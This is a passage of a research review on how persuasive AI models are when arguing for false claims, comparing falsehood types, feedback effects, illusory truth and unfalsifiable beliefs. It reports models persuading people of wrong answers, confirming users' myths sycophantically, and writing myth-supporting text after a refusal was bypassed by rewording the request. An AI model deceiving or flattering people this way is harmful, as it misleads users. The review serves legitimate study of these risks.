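False answers can be hard to defend even when a listener cannot derive a contradiction from them. The other question that the researchers singled out for its high concession rate was whether large or small nuts rise to the top of a shaken container. (Large ones do.) "Small" is physically wrong, but nothing in the question contradicts it. The AI may have conceded because it had learned the correct answer well, or because listeners had seen the effect in a cereal box and said so.

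The AI gave up on false answers more often when the listener disagreed at first (11% of conversations) than when the listener agreed (2.6%). It also gave up more often as a session went on, from 1.9% of false answers in the first conversation to 13.3% in the fifth. But around a fifth of all its concessions came in its opening message, before the listener had pushed back much, and in 14 cases it corrected someone who already agreed with the false answer.

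Concessions explain at most part of the truth advantage. Without the 12 conversations in the pooled sample that ended with the AI conceding, its success rate was 81% when it argued for the truth and 73% when it argued for a falsehood. The evidence for an overall difference then fell just short of the usual statistical threshold, while the effect of confidence became slightly stronger. Excluding these conversations may also hide some of the real advantage, because the AI may have conceded to the listeners who knew enough to resist anything it said.

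GPT-5 never abandoned its answer in 702 conversations. This was partly because the researchers had dropped the sourdough and nut questions by then, but GPT-4.5 had still abandoned 4.6% of its false answers on the remaining questions. Jones and colleagues think the newer model is better at following instructions. If so, people can't rely on a model's reluctance to defend a falsehood as a safeguard.

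### Feedback and expertise

Listeners grew suspicious of the AI when feedback showed them that it had repeatedly argued for false answers. In the third experiment, the final question was the one that the listener had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. It persuaded listeners 67% of the time if they had seen that it was right in the previous four conversations, and 21% of the time if they had seen that it was wrong. Listeners were less suspicious when they were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, an AI that had been wrong in the previous four conversations still persuaded listeners in 61% of the final conversations.

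Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. In the second experiment, the AI that had always been wrong persuaded listeners 89% of the time on the final question, and the one that had always been right did so 90% of the time. In the third, the figures were 48% and 38%, a difference that could be chance. This is odd, because the same listeners had been harder to persuade when the earlier arguments were false. Jones and colleagues suggest that listeners were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Listeners in the second experiment still followed the always-wrong adviser, although they rated it as mistaken more often than the always-right one.

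Outside a laboratory, feedback like this is often missing. Financial or career advice may take years to prove wrong, and by then many other things could explain the bad result. In these experiments, people mostly trusted the AI from the start and lost that trust only when someone told them the AI was wrong.

Participants who reported having studied more physics, logic and probability gave more accurate and more confident answers, but they were no harder to persuade. This is surprising, because listeners who were confident in a correct answer resisted persuasion well. However, few participants were experts, and only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the result is weak evidence of how a physicist would do. In the headline study by Danry and colleagues, people who called themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more than others did after reading a deceptive explanation.

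Enjoyment of hard thinking was a better predictor. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who said they enjoyed thinking hard were more difficult to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale. This fits the prediction that attentive listeners will catch errors they can understand, although the trait may go along with other things that protect people. But Danry and colleagues used a short test of whether people stop to question an intuitive answer, and found that high scorers were no better protected from deceptive explanations. Their participants, though, could not ask the AI any questions.

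### The truth, or what the model would say anyway?

The answer that Jones and colleagues counted as true was always the one the AI would have given if asked directly. They acknowledge that they therefore can't tell whether the AI argued better for true answers because they were true or because they were its own. The second explanation is plausible, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that, on questions with no agreed answer, models persuaded an AI judge more often when they defended positions they already favoured.

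The two explanations lead to different predictions about a model that sincerely holds a misconception. If the truth itself helps, the model should still have trouble defending the misconception to someone who knows better. If the model's own opinion matters instead, it should defend the misconception as well as it defends its true beliefs.

Some evidence suggests that the truth is easier to argue than a falsehood. Human persuaders who had first answered a question wrongly argued for the correct answer at least as successfully as those who had been right from the start, so they did not need to start out believing it. The effect of confidence also suggests this. If the AI just made better arguments for its own opinions, those arguments should have worked better on unsure listeners too, but the advantage almost disappeared at 50% confidence. The confidence result isn't conclusive, because unsure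 listeners may accept good and bad arguments alike.

A direct test would use questions that the model gets wrong when asked neutrally, and have it argue for the true answer with some listeners and the false answer with others. If it was still more convincing when arguing for the true answers, its own opinion could not be the reason. Such questions might be hard to find, because the model would have to get them wrong while some of the listeners confidently got them right.

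## What happens when kinds of false claims are tested side by side?

Jones and colleagues found that the truth advantage varied widely between questions, but they did not set out to compare kinds of falsehood. Two other experiments come closer to such a comparison. Liu and colleagues ran a quiz, first reported in May 2025 as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), and have since added a second study. Danry and colleagues tested GPT-3's explanations using both trivia and news headlines.

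### The quiz

In February 2025, 1,242 Americans took part in the quiz, some as persuaders and the rest as quiz takers. Each quiz taker answered ten two-choice questions, either alone or while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. For each question, the persuader argued for either the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus.

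The questions came from three sets of 18:

| Set | Example | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | Darwin made his scientific voyage on the *Beagle*: true or false? | False |
| Illusion | Which civilisation had no written language, the Incan or the "Shiamesh"? | Shiamesh (invented) |
| Forecasting | Will New York be warmer in two weeks than it is today? | Whichever goes against the recent trend |

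These sets only roughly match the kinds of false claim. The wrong answers in the illusion set were supposed to be inventions, but they included the claims that vampire bats live on insects and that Alexander Hamilton was a Formula One driver. Half of the trivia statements were true, so a persuader on the wrong side of one of those had to deny a fact rather than defend a false claim. Claude told one quiz taker that Darwin sailed on the *Endeavour* and Captain Cook on the *Beagle*, swapping their ships. Some forecasts were very uncertain, while others were nearly settled, such as whether Mike Johnson would still be Speaker of the House two weeks later.

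### Facts and forecasts

Over the whole quiz, Claude's compliance rates were 88.6% for right answers and 45.7% for wrong ones. When Liu and colleagues left out the forecasts, the rates were 94.0% and 40.0%.

These figures are enough to estimate the rates for forecasts alone. Forecasts made up about a third of the questions, so each overall rate should be two-thirds of the factual rate plus one-third of the forecast rate. For wrong answers, the overall rate was 45.7% and the factual rate was 40.0%, which puts the forecast rate at about 57% (3 × 45.7 − 2 × 40.0).

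| | AI argued for the right answer | AI argued for the wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia and illusion | 94% | 40% | 54 points |
| Forecasts (estimated) | 78% | 57% | 21 points |

Wrong forecasts look much easier to argue than wrong facts, mostly because of what listeners would have answered anyway. People who took the quiz alone got about 80% of the factual questions right and, by the same arithmetic, about half of the forecasts. On the factual questions, a persuader with no influence would therefore have scored about 80% when arguing for right answers and 20% when arguing for wrong ones, a gap of 60 points.

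A fairer comparison is how much listeners' answers depended on which side the AI argued. On factual questions, 94% of listeners chose the right answer when the AI argued for it and 60% did when the AI argued against it. For forecasts, the estimates are 78% and 43%. The AI's arguments therefore had about the same effect on both when measured in percentage points (34 for factual questions and 35 for forecasts). Measured in odds, they had a larger effect on factual questions (a factor of about 10, against 5 for forecasts), because going from 80% to 94%, for example, takes stronger evidence than going from 50% to 64%. Neither calculation suggests that the AI was more persuasive on forecasts, where nobody could know the answer.

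Human persuaders may have had more influence on forecasts than on factual questions. The side they took made a difference of about 18 points on factual questions and somewhere in the twenties on forecasts. Perhaps people find it easier to speculate about petrol prices than to invent a convincing history for a fictitious civilisation. But the estimate for forecasts is too rough to rely on, because the calculation triples any error in the overall average.

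Liu and colleagues also defined "wrong" differently for forecasts. They showed persuaders how each quantity had moved over the previous two weeks and counted a continuation of that trend as the right answer. The trend held for 14 of the 18 questions. On the other four, persuaders who were meant to mislead listeners were steering them towards what actually happened.

A further complication is that Claude was instructed to treat the outcome it thought most likely as correct, whatever the trend. To check this, the researchers had Claude label which side the persuader had taken in each conversation. The overall rates hardly changed (88.0% and 45.9%), and the forecast estimates became 76% and 58%.

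Liu and colleagues did not ask listeners for an answer before each conversation, so none of these figures directly measures how many changed their minds. Only the comparison with people who took the quiz alone gives an idea of that number.

### The questions nearly everyone got right

Liu and colleagues reanalyzed their results without 12 of the 54 quiz questions. More than 90% of the people who took the quiz alone had answered each of those 12 correctly. Without them, compliance with the AI's wrong answers rose from 45.7% to 50.2%, but the loss of accuracy caused by its false arguments shrank from 15.1 points to 10.9. These changes seem contradictory, as if the arguments had become both more and less effective. The revised paper reports the same figures.

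Both changes make sense once the 12 easy questions are separated from the other 42. If all the questions came up equally often, the averages imply the following:

| | Compliance with wrong answers | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 easiest questions | about 30% | about 30 points |
| Other 42 questions | 50% | 11 points |

On the easy questions, few listeners ended up with the wrong answer, but hardly any of those who did would have chosen it without the AI. On the harder questions, half ended up wrong, but many of them would have been wrong anyway. Dropping the easy questions therefore removed both the lowest compliance rates and the AI's largest effects.

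Surprisingly, the AI lowered accuracy most on things nearly everyone knows, partly because accuracy had further to fall. The harder questions also included forecasts, where arguing for the "wrong" side sometimes led listeners to the right answer. Luck may have exaggerated the difference too, because only about 33 people answered each question alone, and some questions probably passed the 90% mark by chance. Even so, at most a tenth of people got these questions wrong on their own, so a compliance rate of 30% means the AI misled at least another fifth.

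This fits reasonably well with the finding that people who are confidently right resist false arguments better than others do. About 70% of listeners gave the right answer to the easy questions, but a five-line chat can still mislead some people about a fact that almost everybody knows.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the AI's lead over human persuaders depended on how hard the question was. They found no sign that it did, although they left the 12 easiest questions out of that test.

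### Conspiracies and money

In their second study, Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and replaced the forecasts with 12 questions about conspiracies and six about finance. They chose these subjects because mistakes about them matter more in everyday life. One false financial claim was that gold had beaten the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, over the past century. The AI talked to 374 quiz takers, and another 185 worked alone.

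On the trivia and illusion questions, which both studies used, DeepSeek achieved 91.9% compliance for right answers and 34.7% for wrong ones. Claude achieved 94.0% and 40.0%, but neither difference between the models was statistically significant. The results for factual questions therefore don't seem specific to one model.

Comparing the new subjects with forecasts is harder, because the persuader and the listeners changed along with the questions. The conspiracy questions also combine two different tasks. Six of the 12 claims were false, such as the claim that drug companies are suppressing a cure for cancer. The other six were true, including the claim that the US Public Health Service lied for decades to black men with syphilis in an unethical study. A persuader assigned the wrong answer had to promote a conspiracy theory when the claim was false and deny a real conspiracy when it was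 true. An average over all 12 could hide a large difference between the two tasks.

The finance set has the same problem on a smaller scale, with three true claims and three false ones. One unusual question can also distort an average of six. If an AI persuaded 40% of listeners on five questions and 90% on the sixth, its average would be 48%, which would be weak evidence about financial falsehoods in general.

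### Headlines and trivia

The older experiment by Danry and colleagues distinguishes between calling a false statement true and calling a true one false. About half of its 1,192 participants rated news headlines and the rest rated trivia statements, on the same five-point scale. An AI then told them whether each statement was true or false, and half of its verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a short explanation by GPT-3.

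Their statistical model shows how much a wrong verdict changed the final rating, compared with a correct one:

| Wrong verdict | Verdict alone | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline called true | +0.71 | +1.03 |
| False trivia called true | +1.19 | +1.20 |
| True headline called false | −1.01 | −1.41 |
| True trivia called false | −1.38 | −1.65 |

When the AI gave no explanation, it shifted people's beliefs significantly more on false trivia than on false headlines, in the statistical sense. Adding explanations made false headlines more believable but had almost no effect on false trivia, so the AI's influence on the two became similar. Danry and colleagues suggest that people accept trivia without reasons because they have little invested in it, whereas news matters more to them.

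Plausibility may explain the pattern just as well. One false headline claimed that former vice-president Dick Cheney had been hanged at Guantánamo Bay, while one false trivia item claimed that the letter K is worth four points in Scrabble (it is worth five). After a correct verdict with no explanation, people rated false headlines 1.7 on average and false trivia 2.3, so the headlines seem to have been harder to believe from the start. On the Bayesian account, weak evidence such as an AI's unsupported assertion should then raise belief in the trivia more than in the headlines.

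In all four comparisons, calling a true statement false changed ratings more than calling a false statement true. It may be easier to convince people that a fact is false than that a fiction is true, but the statements again differed in other ways. Only 11 of the 28 headlines were false, and most of those were outlandish, while the true ones were mostly ordinary political news. It is easier to doubt an ordinary report than to believe in a secret execution. The explanations may also have differed in quality. When the researchers had GPT-4 estimate how well each deceptive explanation would seem to support its verdict, the denials of true headlines scored higher on average.

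The comparison with trivia was not preregistered. The version published later, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), does not include it and covers only the 589 people who rated headlines.

### Reasons that don't support the claim

Danry and colleagues also found a limit on what false explanations can achieve. They called an explanation logically valid if the verdict would have to be true whenever the explanation was. GPT-3 defended the false statement that Meryl Streep has never won an Academy Award by writing that she had been nominated once and never won, which is valid but untrue. It defended a false headline about Planned Parenthood announcing an event called "Abort-a-Palooza" by writing that the organisation was launching a bus tour. This explanation is invalid because a bus tour would not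 show that the announcement had happened.

People rated false headlines 0.35 points lower when the AI's explanation was invalid than when it was valid (*p* = 0.02). That difference is about a third of the full effect of a wrong verdict with an explanation. Validity made no clear difference when the AI called true headlines false (*p* = 0.13) or when it defended false trivia (*p* = 0.50). In the published version, Danry and colleagues conclude that people need a logical explanation before they will believe a false headline.

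The evidence for this is thin. It rests on four valid explanations and seven invalid ones, and each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the effect of valid reasoning can't be separated from the plausibility of the headline. For example, a valid explanation defended the claim that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it, while an invalid one defended the story about Cheney's execution. People might well have found the Musk story easier to believe whatever reasons GPT-3 gave. A better test would write both a valid and an invalid explanation for each headline and show each version to different people.

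GPT-4's ratings of the explanations offer some further support. Belief in false headlines rose more when the stated reasons seemed to support them, with an estimated difference of 1.26 points between no apparent support and full support. How true the reasons seemed made no detectable difference. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers ran the analysis after seeing the main results and GPT-4's ratings were guesses at how people would react.

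Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to spot illogical arguments. It is useful to ask whether a reason, if true, would prove the claim. People could reject the bus tour argument this way, but rejecting the one about Meryl Streep requires knowing about her Oscars. The habit is probably also less useful than it used to be, because GPT-3 often gave reasons that had little to do with its verdict, and newer models rarely do.

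### Why there are so few comparisons

Hardly anyone else has compared how well an AI can argue for different kinds of falsehood. Most researchers study one kind closely, as Costello and colleagues did with conspiracy theories. A comparison needs many claims of each kind as well as many participants. With another thousand participants, researchers could measure more precisely how people respond to the same 11 false headlines, but they still wouldn't know whether people would respond the same way to other headlines.

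Research on correcting false beliefs is just as uneven. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), which concerns misconceptions about psychology, points out that most earlier work dealt with conspiracy theories or political attitudes, and suggests that the results may not carry over to ordinary misconceptions. Conspiracy beliefs often support one another, so a broad challenge to one can weaken several, while an ordinary misconception may need its own correction. If that is right, an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory could draw on the listener's related beliefs, but it would have fewer to use when arguing for a mistake about how memory works. Nobody seems to have tested this.

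*Just the Facts* (2026) sorts beliefs more usefully, although the AI in its two studies argued against conspiracy theories. Another AI model labelled each participant's belief as false, partly true, plausible or too vague to check. When the persuading AI argued against vague beliefs, the share of its claims that were specific and factual was 13 percentage points lower than when it argued against false ones, and it made general claims more often. An AI defending a vague belief might likewise have fewer specific facts to offer, but it would also face fewer that could refute it. The comparison doesn't measure how many people the AI convinced, and only about 50 of the nearly 2,200 participants held a belief too vague to check.

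## Are popular misconceptions easier to defend than new errors?

Nobody seems to have compared how convincingly an AI argues for popular misconceptions and for new errors that listeners found equally believable at the start. But the main difference between the two is that people have usually heard the misconception before, often many times, and psychologists have studied that kind of familiarity for decades.

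### Familiar statements seem truer

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have come across it before, even if they have learned nothing about it since. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of statements and rate how interesting each one is. They then judge the truth of a longer list that mixes those statements with new ones. The usual explanation is that repeated statements are easier to process and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth.

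Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after adjusting for small studies with weak results that appeared to be missing from the literature. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would score higher than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

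Repetition can make a false claim more believable even to people who know the correct answer. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, tested this with statements that contradicted things their participants knew. For example, people who knew that the one-eyed giant of Greek myth is a cyclops still rated the claim that it is the Minotaur as more true if they had read the claim twice. The results fitted best with a model in which people search their memories only when a statement doesn't already feel familiar.

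*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenges that model. It reanalysed seven earlier data sets and found that the opposite model, in which people check what they know first and rely on familiarity only if they find nothing, fitted them about equally well. In a new experiment, 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and implausible falsehoods. Repetition increased "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fitted these results much better than its rival. In a second experiment with 126 students, repetition clearly raised belief in true statements but had no detectable effect on false ones, such as the claim that a helicopter is an aeroplane without an engine. Knowledge therefore seems to reduce the effect but not stop it completely.

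### Comparing claims that are equally plausible

In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that repetition did not increase belief in "The Earth is a perfect square", although it did increase belief in statements that were even slightly plausible. A smaller effect on absurd statements does not prove that knowledge protects people from the influence of repetition, because if almost everybody is certain that a statement is false, a small increase in belief will not change their answers.

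In a later experiment, 503 people judged 80 statements that ranged from absurd to obvious. Overall, they called 48% of new statements true and 52% of repeated ones. The effect of repetition was largest for statements that about half of them believed, and it shrank towards both ends of the range. Simulations showed that this pattern is expected if repetition makes every statement seem truer by the same small amount, because that changes the answers only of people who were nearly undecided.

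Differences in plausibility can be mistaken for differences between kinds of claim. In an earlier experiment, repetition increased belief in trivia about four times as much as belief in conspiracy theories, but participants also found the conspiracy theories less plausible. Bowes and Fazio (2026), in *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, therefore paired each conspiracy theory with an equally believable false trivia statement. For example, the claim that vaccines contain tiny mind-control devices was paired with the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone that occurs over land. Among 296 Americans, repetition raised truth ratings on a scale from 1 to 6 by 0.15 points for trivia and 0.08 for conspiracy theories. That difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.061), although a secondary analysis did find a small difference.

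These increases are also tiny. An extra 0.15 points is 3% of the scale, while the AI that argued for conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' research raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different claims and listeners, but hearing a claim one more time evidently raises belief much less than hearing a case for it.

Popular misconceptions probably start out more believable than new errors because people have already heard them many times. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the statements seemed truer the more often people saw them, but the second exposure made the most difference and later ones added less and less. An AI that repeats a well-known misconception during a conversation will therefore probably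 make it only slightly more believable. Repeating a new error should have a larger effect, because the listener is hearing it for the first few times.

That last step is an inference, and the boost may be small in practice. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.10 standard deviations when people judged a statement's truth at first exposure, compared with 0.42 when they did an unrelated task. Persuasion experiments usually begin by asking participants what they believe, which may reduce the effect in the same way.

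### The case for new errors

A popular misconception leaves less room for persuasion, because many listeners already believe it. Many misconceptions also come with a well-known rebuttal. Plenty of people know the claim that ostriches bury their heads in the sand mainly as an example of something that isn't true. Ye and colleagues found that people rated a statement as slightly less true than a new one (by 0.18 standard deviations) if they had first seen it with a sign that it was false, such as feedback or an unreliable source. Feedback had a large effect, while labelling the statement false had no reliable effect, although few studies tested each type of sign. Nobody has debunked a new error yet, so listeners have to work out for themselves what is wrong with it.

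New information may also be attractive in itself. Ye and colleagues note that false information can spread further and faster online than true information. The best-known evidence is a 2018 analysis of Twitter by Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral. They traced about 126,000 stories that fact-checkers had investigated and found that people were 70% more likely to retweet the false ones. The false stories also differed more from what users had recently seen, and replies to them expressed more surprise.

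Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander later showed that false stories spread in much the same pattern as true stories that reached the same number of people. False stories still reached more people. This could be due to novelty, but they also differed from true stories in other ways, and fact-checkers don't choose stories at random. More importantly, people retweet stories they find worth passing on, even ones they doubt. The Twitter data are therefore weak evidence that a novel error is easier to argue to someone deciding whether it is true.

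### Errors that models learn from people

Language models learn by predicting human text, so they can learn common mistakes from it. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans called such errors "imitative falsehoods" in 2021 and wrote a test for them, TruthfulQA. It has 817 questions with popular wrong answers, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models tended to do worse, presumably because they had learned the mistakes more thoroughly.

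Models have since become much better at rejecting myths. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested four models on 50 myths from a book on popular psychology, such as the claims that we use only 10% of our brains and that handwriting reveals personality. In earlier research, two groups of people had endorsed 51% and 63% of them. When simply asked whether each statement was true, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each endorsed 8%, Llama 3.3 endorsed 22% and GPT-4o endorsed 24%.

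The comparison may make the models look better than they are. All 50 statements count as false, so a model that called everything false would get a perfect score, and Koopman and Zuccon did not include true statements to catch this. Some of the "myths" are also debatable, such as the claims that psychiatric labels cause harm and that intelligence tests are biased against certain groups.

Wording can also make models look better than they are. If true answers on a test usually sound like debunkings, a model can pick them out without knowing the facts. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) describes a way to prevent this: have a model write false answers that sound like debunkings but assert the myth. For example, one false answer to the question of whether the Great Wall can be seen from the Moon begins "No, nothing on Earth rivals the Wall's visibility".

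Other results suggest that the improvement is real. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 rejected 99.6% of the false claims in the easiest group and 95.3% in the hardest before it was given any evidence for them. An AI that defends a popular misconception today can therefore usually identify it as false.

That does not stop it from arguing. Koopman and Zuccon also had a model write a short passage in support of each myth. It refused for eight of them, but wrote those as well after the researchers changed the request. They then gave the passages to the four models as background information and asked about the myths again:

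| Model | Myths endorsed when simply asked | Myths endorsed after a supporting passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 22% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 51% |
| Llama 4 | 8% | 4% |

Three of the four models endorsed far more myths after reading an argument for them. However, they had to answer "given the following information", so they may have been repeating the passage rather than changing their view. Passages that argued against the myths cut endorsement to 8% for GPT-4o and to zero for the others. Models can evidently draw on existing arguments for both sides of a familiar myth, because people have written so much about it. To defend a new error, a model would have to invent the arguments itself.

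### When models argue models out of the truth

Experiments in which one model tries to mislead another provide some evidence that models are harder to mislead about well-known subjects. These experiments are cheap to run, so researchers can test thousands of claims.

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, used GPT-4o to write arguments against correct answers to yes-or-no questions, and showed them to six other models over four rounds. The arguments relied on repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each round, the researchers asked the question again separately to check whether the answer had really changed. On average, the models kept their correct answers on 43.5% of general-knowledge questions but only 18% of medical ones. GPT-4o-mini, the most resistant of the six, kept its correct answers on 84% and 43%.

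The medical questions came from research papers, so the models' training data presumably covered them less than the general-knowledge subjects. The models may also have got more of the medical questions wrong initially. The scoring counts those wrong answers as successful resistance, so the real gap could be larger. But a falsehood about a specialised subject can still be familiar, and medical questions may be harder for other reasons. Some models may also have changed their answers to be agreeable rather than because they were convinced. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o-mini to keep correct answers even against persuasive arguments, its average resistance rose from 60% to 95%.

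*The Facade of Truth* reports a similar pattern for GPT-5. After one round of fabricated evidence, the model rejected 77% of the false claims in the easiest group but only 39% of those in the hardest. After five rounds, it rejected 63% and 25%. The fabricated evidence misled the model most on the hardest group, where it had been slightly less reliable to begin with.

*When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025) comes closest to comparing misconceptions with other errors. In the experiment, one copy of a model neutrally explained the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question, while another argued forcefully for a wrong one. A third copy read both and chose between them. Agarwal and Khanna repeated this with five small open models and measured how often the judge was wrong, weighting each answer by the judge's confidence. For example, if a judge is right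 on one question with a confidence of 0.3 and wrong on another with a confidence of 0.9, its plain error rate is 50%, but its weighted rate is 75% (0.9 divided by 1.2).

By this measure, questions about science and a small category of confusions between similar names misled the judges more than some of the questions about misconceptions did. A typical misconception was that sharks can't get cancer. One of the questions about names asked which Spanish club whose name starts with "Real" helped found La Liga and plays in white and black. The persuader argued for Real Madrid, but the answer is Real Union. Ordinary questions also misled most of the models more often than those that TruthfulQA labels adversarial. The models may have learned to recognize classic trick questions, or they may have seen this well-known test during training.

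These results are weak evidence against the idea that popular misconceptions are easier to defend. Several categories had too few questions for their averages to be reliable. Nearly all of TruthfulQA's wrong answers are things people might believe, so the experiment did not test new errors separately. The model defending the truth also could not reply, so the judges saw a neutral explanation beside a passionate one.

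A similar problem affects research on new misinformation. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models rate the credibility of real news and of claims that fact-checkers had already rejected as false. On a seven-point scale, two of the models rated the real news about two points higher. They rated it only 0.4 to 0.6 points higher than new stories that AI had written to be misleading. This smaller gap may not show that models recognise old falsehoods better than new ones. The researchers audited 150 of the new stories and found that 114 were true and none was verifiably false, so the models may have trusted the stories because there was little wrong with them.

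A model can be talked into a false claim even when the claim is familiar. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), a version of DeepSeek at first resisted the claim that the Earth is flat, which is among the most often refuted false claims, but gave in after the user turned the conversation from evidence to personal trust. People rarely abandon a belief on which so much else depends, so results with AI listeners may be a poor guide to how people would respond.

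### Confirming, planting and defending

Much of the disagreement over whether misconceptions are easier to argue for comes from treating three tasks as one. A persuader may confirm a misconception the listener already holds, persuade someone who doubts it, or defend it against an opponent who knows the subject.

Popular misconceptions have a clear advantage when an AI is confirming what a user already believes, since nobody yet believes a new error. If people endorse more than half of a list of psychological myths, a chatbot that agrees with whatever they say will often confirm a falsehood. Models can do this even when nobody asks them to argue. In general, the models that Koopman and Zuccon tested endorsed the most myths when the user began with "I truly believe". *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (2025) examined questions that assume a false claim, as its title does. Models that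 correctly identified a claim as false when asked directly often failed to challenge it when a question assumed it. But a high compliance rate in these cases is weak evidence of a good argument, because the user needed no persuading.

Whether misconceptions or new errors are easier to plant is harder to judge, because it depends on why the listener is doubtful. Someone who doubts a popular misconception may have already heard the case for it and rejected it, while someone who doubts a new error may just find it a little unlikely and have no prepared objection. If both listeners initially give their claims the same probability, the new error should therefore be somewhat easier to plant. The misconception could be easier if it feels plausible in a way that people's stated probabilities don't capture, or if the AI has better material to draw on. Existing experiments show only that each can be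 planted. Costello and colleagues raised belief in existing conspiracy theories among unsure listeners, and Liu and colleagues persuaded some quiz takers to choose invented answers. To compare the two, researchers would need to match misconceptions and new errors for plausibility, as Bowes and Fazio matched conspiracy theories and trivia, and then have the same AI argue for both.

Against an informed opponent, a popular misconception is probably harder to defend than a new error, because the opponent is likely to know the standard arguments for it and how to answer them. With a new error, the opponent may be able to say only that they have never heard of it, which is good evidence from a specialist but may not persuade a judge who knows nothing about the subject. Agarwal and Khanna provide the best experimental support, finding that some misconceptions misled judges less than other errors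 did, but their experiment used small models and gave the truthful side no chance to reply. New errors that contradict a well-documented fact, such as the name of a country's capital, are easier to rebut because the opponent can supply the right answer.

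## Is a claim easier to argue when it cannot be checked?

A listener can often expose a new error by looking it up. A false claim that can't be checked during the conversation avoids this risk, but how much that helps the persuader depends on why the listener can't check it.

### Four kinds of uncheckable claim

Philosophers call some claims unfalsifiable because no evidence could settle them. The claim that the universe appeared five minutes ago, complete with fossils and false memories, fits every observation as well as the ordinary history does. In Bayesian terms, any observation has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind.

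A claim about the future can eventually be checked, but perhaps too late. A buyer who hears that house prices in Leeds will fall next year has to decide now whether to buy. Some relevant evidence already exists, such as interest rates, so a good argument can reasonably change the buyer's mind.

Sometimes the evidence exists but the listener doesn't have it. For example, a mechanic says that a gearbox is about to fail, and the customer can't see inside it. The judges who decided debates about short stories they couldn't read were in the same position as the customer. Unlike the person predicting house prices, the mechanic may know for certain that the claim is false.

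Other claims are so vague that nothing counts against them. If a company advertises that its supplement "supports your body's natural balance", no change in the buyer's health would prove the claim wrong. People can easily accept such a claim because it rules out so little. It does harm when they take it to mean something definite, for example that the supplement will cure their headaches.

A checkable claim can also become unfalsifiable. This may happen to a conspiracy theory once its believers treat missing evidence as proof of a cover-up.

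### Beliefs that nothing can refute

*The psychological advantage of unfalsifiability* (Friesen, Campbell and Kay, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on unfalsifiable claims, four studies with 575 participants in all. In the first, 103 American adults read about an invented physicist who said either that science would probably never discover whether the supernatural exists or that it might one day be able to test whether God exists. Highly religious participants who read the first version reported stronger religious belief than those who read the second.

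Each participant read one of two passages, according to *When being unfalsifiable is a good thing*, a summary on the website Science on Religion. It isn't clear which passage made the difference. Friesen describes religious people as believing more strongly when they read that belief in God would always be untestable. Fradera (2015), in *When our beliefs are threatened by facts, we turn to unfalsifiable justifications*, describes the same result as religious people wavering when they read that science could settle the question. To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers would have needed a third group that read about something else.

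The second experiment was about Barack Obama's performance as president. Some participants learned that they could at any time look up figures on issues such as job creation. This made his opponents less critical and, to a lesser extent, his supporters less generous. People may make more extreme claims when they aren't thinking about how someone could check them.

In the other two experiments, the researchers challenged people's beliefs. Some religious participants read that the discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, had removed society's need for God. Compared with those who read an unthreatening version, they gave untestable reasons for faith, such as that a moral life would be impossible without God, more weight relative to testable ones, such as archaeological evidence. Supporters and opponents of same-sex marriage were more inclined to call the issue a matter of moral opinion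 after reading findings about the children of same-sex couples that challenged their position.

The religious result has another possible explanation, which the researchers acknowledge, according to Tom Rees's Patheos article *Why are unfalsifiable beliefs so attractive?* (2014). A religion's core beliefs may happen to be untestable, so people under threat might just be holding on to what matters most to them. The same-sex marriage result makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, because in that case people changed how they described the issue itself.

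*Why People "Fly from Facts"* (Campbell and Friesen, 2015) gives the example of a parent who says that a study linked vaccines to autism, learns that later research found no link, and replies that parents have a right to decide for their own children anyway. Medical evidence can't refute that reply, but the reply gives no reason to think vaccines cause autism. A listener who remembers the original claim can see that the parent has stopped defending it.

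Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, which matches published findings with attempts to reproduce them, lists 137 studies from the same journal but not this one. Its absence is only weak evidence that no attempt exists.
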